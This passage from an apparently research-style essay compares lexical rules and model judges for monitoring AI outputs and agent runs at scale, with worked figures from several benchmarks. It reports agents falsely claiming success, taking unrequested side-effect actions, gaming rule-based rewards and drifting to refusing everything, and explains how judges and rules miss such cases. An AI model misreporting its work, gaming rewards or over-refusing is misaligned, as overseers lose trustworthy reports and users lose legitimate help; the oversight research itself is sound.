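The other explanation is that the human labels favoured the rule. *Facts Without Rules*, for example, used a list of forbidden phrases and their variants to detect leaks, alongside a model judge. The researchers built the list by reading and labelling 144 outputs, so, as they point out, it is perfectly accurate on those outputs by construction. They added the judge because the list can't detect paraphrases in new outputs.

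In the Salesforce study, the overlap rule caught every labelled leak but raised some false alarms, so the labels can't have been a simple copy of the rule's output. Either the sample happened to contain no loosely paraphrased leaks, or the annotators did not count them as leaks. If the annotators did not count them, the rule's perfect recall is partly a result of the labelling.

Definitions can favour the judge in the same way. Xie and colleagues gave their annotators a definition under which apologies and disclaimers don't count, and a phrase list works by matching those.

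### An experiment to separate the explanations

One labelled set could test all of this. It might contain 300 near-verbatim leaks, 300 paraphrased leaks and 300 harmless replies, including some that quote the prompt's documents for a good reason. Annotators would label separately whether each reply disclosed secret information and whether it copied the wording, without seeing any grader's output. The overlap rule and several judges, from a small 2024 model to a current frontier model, would grade every reply, with the judges following the annotators' instructions.

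The evaluator would not need a new sample for each share of paraphrases. If a share u of the leaks are paraphrased, then

recall = (1 − u) × recall on copies + u × recall on paraphrases.

The same 900 replies therefore give each grader's balanced accuracy for any value of u. For a grader near 0.90, the margin of error would be at most about 2.4 points.

If the break-even calculation is right, the rule's lead over a judge like GPT-4 should disappear when about a fifth of the leaks are paraphrased. If the lead comes from using old judges, a current model should beat the rule even when no leaks are paraphrased. If it comes from how the replies were labelled, then on the same replies the rule should win when annotators label copied wording and lose when they label disclosed information.

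## Rules and judges in large-scale oversight

An AI company may need to supervise millions of outputs a day, but people can read only a tiny share of them. Many of these outputs are now agent runs rather than single replies. In an agent run, a model carries out a task by opening web pages, editing files and executing commands. A grader has to decide from a long record of actions whether the agent did what the user asked, and whether it did anything else.

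Rules for agents can check more than wording. Some check the end state, such as whether an order exists in a shop's database. Others search the action log for particular commands. These checks are as repeatable as lexical metrics, though not all of them are lexical, and they too detect only what their designers anticipated.

### Grading what agents did

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks of web tasks, such as shopping, posting on a forum and using office software. Six experts labelled the runs as successful or not. On a subset that two of them labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The study compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 model judges and of the benchmarks' own rules.

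A positive here is a successful run, so recall is the share of successful runs that a grader accepts. The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes rejected, per 100 successes | Failures accepted, per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 44 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 17 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 10 | 50 |
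| NNetNav judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 52.5% | 82.4% | 18 | 75 |

GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12 judges. It made about as many errors as the rules (53 against 55 per 100 successes), but its errors were mostly too lenient, while the rules were too strict. For example, one task asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, and the rule accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence failed.

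Neither grader ranked the agents correctly on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

| Agent | Success rate by experts | By rules | By GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The rules and the model judge both ranked Qwen above GPT-4o because their errors varied by agent. The rules gave Qwen 89% of the score that experts gave it, but gave Claude only 56% of its expert score.

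Some of the judge's errors came from relying on the agent's account. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and accepted the run. A rule that checked whether the page was filtered would have detected the failure.

In safety work, whether an agent succeeded matters less than what else it did. The experts therefore marked runs in which an agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, such as buying products nobody asked for. Lù and colleagues give these scores for one judge, GPT-4o mini, which found 70.8% of such runs with a precision of 7.2%. The scores are consistent with about 72 runs with side effects among the 1,106 in the test set, or 6.5%, so the judge must have flagged nearly two thirds of all runs. Flagging runs at random would have given a precision of about 6.5%, which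 is almost as good.

Rules did much better in a benchmark of phone agents from August 2026. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 runs across 59 Android apps. On the 205 runs from AndroidWorld, a set of tasks whose rules check the state of the phone, the published scores correspond to these counts:

| Grader | Successes rejected (of 78) | Failures accepted (of 127) | Balanced accuracy |
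|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's rules | 10 | 1 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 11 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5 | 18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 4 | 0.86 |

The rules made 11 errors and GPT-5-mini made 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AndroidWorld's rules probably accept more of the successful runs than the web rules do because a phone setting is either on or off, regardless of how the agent describes it. However, someone has to write a check for every task.

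### Judges and rare violations

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* uses a program to grade seven of its 11 measures and a model judge to grade the other four. The program compares files before and after a coding agent's run, or analyses the structure of the code. It can detect, for example, whether the agent deleted a file it should have kept. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the action log. Three annotators labelled 200 runs to test the judge on its four measures.

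| What the judge had to detect | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Reading too few or too many files | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Failing to follow the instructions | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Unnecessary changes to the computing environment | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Excessive use of computing resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

The judge did best on the question most like a rule, where it received a list of files and had to check whether the agent had opened exactly those.

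The last two kinds of violation are rare. The published figures, combined with two other judges' scores on the same runs, imply that the 200 runs contained only one real environment violation and three real cases of excessive resource use. None of the three judges found the environment violation, and Gemini flagged 14 other runs for it, all false alarms by the human standard. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none of the cases of excessive resource use, while DeepSeek-V3.2 found two but flagged 105 runs.

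One true case is too few to estimate Gemini's recall, but 14 false alarms out of 14 flags give clear reason to doubt its precision. The benchmark still relies on Gemini for one of its most striking results, that one agent compromised its environment in 53% of a group of tasks. The labelled sample does not support a figure that high. Gemini and the annotators may disagree partly because the annotators were told to leave out most file changes that other measures already covered, and Gemini's prompt did not mention this.

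### Ways to combine them

If one grader is too strict and the other too lenient, an evaluator might hope to do better with both. Suppose that they have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, and that their errors are independent. Then:

- Accepting a run if either grader accepts it gives a recall of 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) and a false-alarm rate of 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).
- Accepting a run only if both accept it gives a recall of r₁r₂ and a false-alarm rate of f₁f₂.

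The table applies this to the web rules and GPT-4o, assuming that 27% of runs succeed, as on the three largest of the five benchmarks.

| Accept the run if | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule accepts it | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| The judge accepts it | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Either accepts it | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Both accept it | 0.46 | 0.005 | 0.97 |

Requiring both would work well for selecting successful runs as training examples, where including a failed run does more harm than missing a successful one, but it would give a poor estimate of the success rate.

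Assuming that graders make independent errors is optimistic, because some runs are hard for every grader. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods that all used GPT-5-mini, accepting a run if at least three methods did. Precision was 90.0% and recall 93.3%, which works out to an accuracy of about 91%, compared with 90.8% for the best single method. A rule and a judge may share fewer errors than six prompts to one model, but that needs testing.

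Running both graders on everything also saves no money. It is cheaper to apply the rule first and use the judge only for cases the rule can't settle. SPA-Bench, one of the phone benchmarks that Wang and colleagues drew on, works this way. A rule checks the final screenshot for elements that people have listed for each task, and a judge examines the run only if the match is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues had to omit the rule from their comparison because the other benchmarks had no such lists.

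When violations are rare, running the rule before the judge creates a dilemma. An evaluator looking for leaked prompts could use the rule to identify verbatim copies and send everything else to the judge. But if 1% of outputs contain leaks, the judge still has to process at least 99% of all outputs. Sending the judge only what the rule flags would avoid nearly all of that work, but paraphrased leaks would never reach the judge.

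The judge can also run first, followed by a string check of its evidence. *OPENNOVELTY* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether earlier papers undermine a new paper's claim to originality. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the new paper with each earlier one. If it decides the earlier paper refutes the claim, it must quote a passage from each. A program then searches the two texts for the quotations, allowing for small differences. If it can't find them, the system changes the verdict to "cannot refute".

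The check catches evidence that the judge invented, a serious fault that a rule can find easily. It misses genuine quotations that don't support the verdict and earlier papers that the judge wrongly dismissed. The system's designers accept more missed refutations because a false accusation would harm a paper's authors. They have run the system on more than 500 conference submissions but left a comparison with expert verdicts to future work.

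The same check could work for leaks with no fixed wording, because the judge would quote the output it is grading rather than the secret. Evaluators who worry more about missed leaks than false alarms should have a person review flags with unverified quotations instead of dismissing them.

These arrangements all need a human-labelled sample to measure their errors and to correct the reported rates with the formula used earlier for ranking models. It makes sense to sample at a higher rate where the graders disagree, and then weight the results to compensate. Missed violations are hard to rule out among the outputs that neither grader flagged. Suppose there are 980,000 of these outputs, and people read 300 without finding a violation. The true share could still be as high as 1% (the upper 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number read), which would mean 9,800 missed violations. To show that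 there are fewer than 100, people would have to read about 29,000 outputs without finding any.

### When a judge relies on an incomplete record

Another way to combine rules and judges is to show the judge what the rule found, but a test published in November 2026 suggests this can make the judge worse. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied judges that check whether an answer cites a document that is still in force. Builders of such systems often give the judge a record of which document replaced which, but these records are seldom complete.

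The test used 48 replacements among the RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. The publisher's index lists every replacement, so the correct verdicts were known without human labelling. In one case, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the specification of the protocol for sending email. Shah and colleagues wrote four kinds of answer to questions about which document specified something on a given date:

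- a faulty answer citing the replaced document
- a correct answer citing its replacement
- a correct answer citing the old document on a date before the replacement existed
- a correct answer, from a different pair of documents, citing one that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

The judge's input always included the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but the summaries left out any sentence stating that one document had replaced the other. In some conditions, the input also included a line from the record. A fault counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason.

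With a correct record, three judges caught all 48 faults and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A simple lookup in the record, without a language model, also caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The lookup caught none of those 24 faults. The table shows how many each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
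|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the damaged record than with no record, even though it still had both documents. The judges made no comment on most of the faults they missed. The same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half, although the two halves shared 12 replacements.

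Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" helped little. The new wording is true, so a rule can mislead a judge without stating anything false. Describing the record as unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three judges, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The warning brought back false alarms along with the catches. With no record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 documents that had only been updated. The record, which was correct about those documents, reduced this to 0, and the warning raised it to 8 again. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing both.

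Whether a record is worth showing to a judge therefore depends on how complete it is. If each judge's catch rate on missing entries stays the same, the record would have to contain about 89% of replacements for Gemini to catch more faults with it than without it. The figure is about 93% for GPT-5.5, 67% for Gemma and 63% for Claude. These estimates ignore the false alarms that a record prevents.

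It is unclear why the judges followed the record. It may have been reasonable to rely on something presented as an official lookup, or a short explicit line may have outweighed evidence that the judges had to infer. Shah and colleagues also gave the judges the option to report that the record conflicted with the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, so it had often detected a conflict that the original answer format gave it no way to report. GPT-5.5 used the option twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

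The test covers one collection of documents, in which a replacement usually repeats much of the old title and summary. The numbers may not hold for leaks or refusals, but the same risk could well apply. A judge that reads "no match found" from a string search might pass a paraphrased leak that it would otherwise have caught. An evaluator can avoid this by having the judge grade the output without seeing the rule's result, then combining the two verdicts.

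An evaluation would miss the problem if it always supplied a correct record or counted only the faults a judge catches. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults from the texts alone, about as many as the best judges, but it also wrongly flagged 43 of the 48 answers that cited the old document while it was still current.

### When the rule becomes a training target

Developers also use graders to train models, rewarding outputs that pass. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this with lexical metrics for unlearning. It teaches a model to decline questions about a particular person, such as Stephen King, while still answering similar questions about others, such as J.K. Rowling.

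The model first learns to refuse from examples. It then practises on both kinds of question and earns up to one point per response:

- For a question about Stephen King, it earns half a point if the response matches a refusal pattern such as "don't know", and half a point if the response mentions his name.
- For a question about someone else, it earns half a point if the response matches no refusal pattern, and half a point if its ROUGE-L score against the original model's answer is above a threshold.

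This reward takes little enough compute to calculate for every practice response, but a model can earn it in unintended ways. For example, the response "I don't know everything about Stephen King, but he wrote *The Shining*" would seem to earn the full point, although it reveals what the model was supposed to forget.

A rule that identifies refusals by matching a pattern can agree with people's judgments before training and still be unsafe to optimize. Suppose that 95 of every 100 responses matching the pattern are real refusals and the other five hedge and then reveal a fact. The rule would be good for measuring a refusal rate, but in training all 100 responses earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the model away from the five. If hedged answers are easier for the model to produce, or earn the reward more reliably, their share can grow. The 95% figure may then no longer hold, because people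 checked only responses produced before training.

In this case the model doesn't seem to have exploited the pattern much. On questions about the forgotten people, the average ROUGE-L score fell from 76.9 to 27.7 with one of the training algorithms. Hedged answers that still gave the facts would probably have kept the score higher, though ROUGE-L can miss a fact stated in different words. The method also penalized the model for moving too far from the version that had learned to refuse from examples, which limits how much it can exploit the reward.

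Another experiment in the same study shows how the reward can fail. When the researchers replaced the questions about other people with unrelated material, the score on facts that the model should have kept fell to 23.6, compared with 73.7 for the full method and 87.6 before training. The score on forgotten facts also fell further, to 19.9, which would look like an improvement on its own. The model had drifted towards refusing everything, which fully satisfies a reward that checks for a refusal pattern.

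A rule that checks an end state is harder to satisfy with words alone. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent four times on AndroidWorld's easier tasks, once with the benchmark's rules as the reward and three times with a model judge. The agent's best success rate was 54.6% with the rules, 45.4% with GPT-5-mini, 42.6% with GPT-5.2 and 39.9% with Qwen. However, the same rules apparently also determined the final success rates, so an agent that had learned to exploit a gap in them would have scored well in both training and evaluation. Part of the rules' lead may therefore not reflect better performance.

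That problem has less effect on the comparison between the three judges. GPT-5.2 and Qwen each made 23 errors on the labelled runs, but Qwen accepted 18 failures and GPT-5.2 only four. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better than the one trained with Qwen, which fits the idea that rewarding failures is worse than overlooking successes. This evidence is weak, because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

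Model judges can be exploited too. If a judge accepts an agent's claim to have applied a filter, using that judge as the reward will teach the agent to make such claims. Whichever grader provides the reward, people need to label a fresh sample of outputs after training, and a different grader should measure the result.

### The case for each

People who prefer rules point out that a rule takes almost no computation per verdict. Even the economical judge designed by Wang and colleagues used about 3,500 tokens per run, or 3.5 billion for a million runs. A rule will also give the same result next year, while a developer may change or withdraw the model behind a judge. Rules are also easier to inspect and fix. Kashif and colleagues could trace missed refusals to a curly apostrophe and correct the rule, but nobody can trace a judge's error to one line of code.

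Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. A rule takes little compute to run but can take a lot of work to write, especially if every task needs its own. Judges can also give fairly consistent verdicts even when their wording varies. In the pilot of the document test, repeating a set of 72 requests to Gemini changed 30 of the replies but only one catch.

The argument for judges is that the most serious harms have no fixed wording. Dangerous advice, manipulation and the disclosure of someone's illness can each be worded in many ways. A rule that misses most of them, as pattern matching did in *AgentLeak*, will keep missing them at any scale, so its low cost and consistency are worth little.

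Defenders of rules can reply that a judge may also measure the wrong thing, and that this is harder to notice. Gemini gave plausible written reasons for the 14 environment violations it mistakenly reported, and only human labels revealed the errors. Judges do worst on some of the harms that are supposed to justify using them, such as side effects and inappropriate disclosures.

Developers can resolve part of this dispute if they can turn a harm into something a program can check. A program can detect many violations of an instruction such as "do not damage the user's files" by comparing the files before and after a run, even though the instruction has no fixed wording. Planting a unique code in a confidential document likewise makes copying easy to detect. The dispute remains for harms that depend on what a text means to its reader. There may be no useful rule for those harms, which leaves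 a choice between judges with and without a measured error rate.
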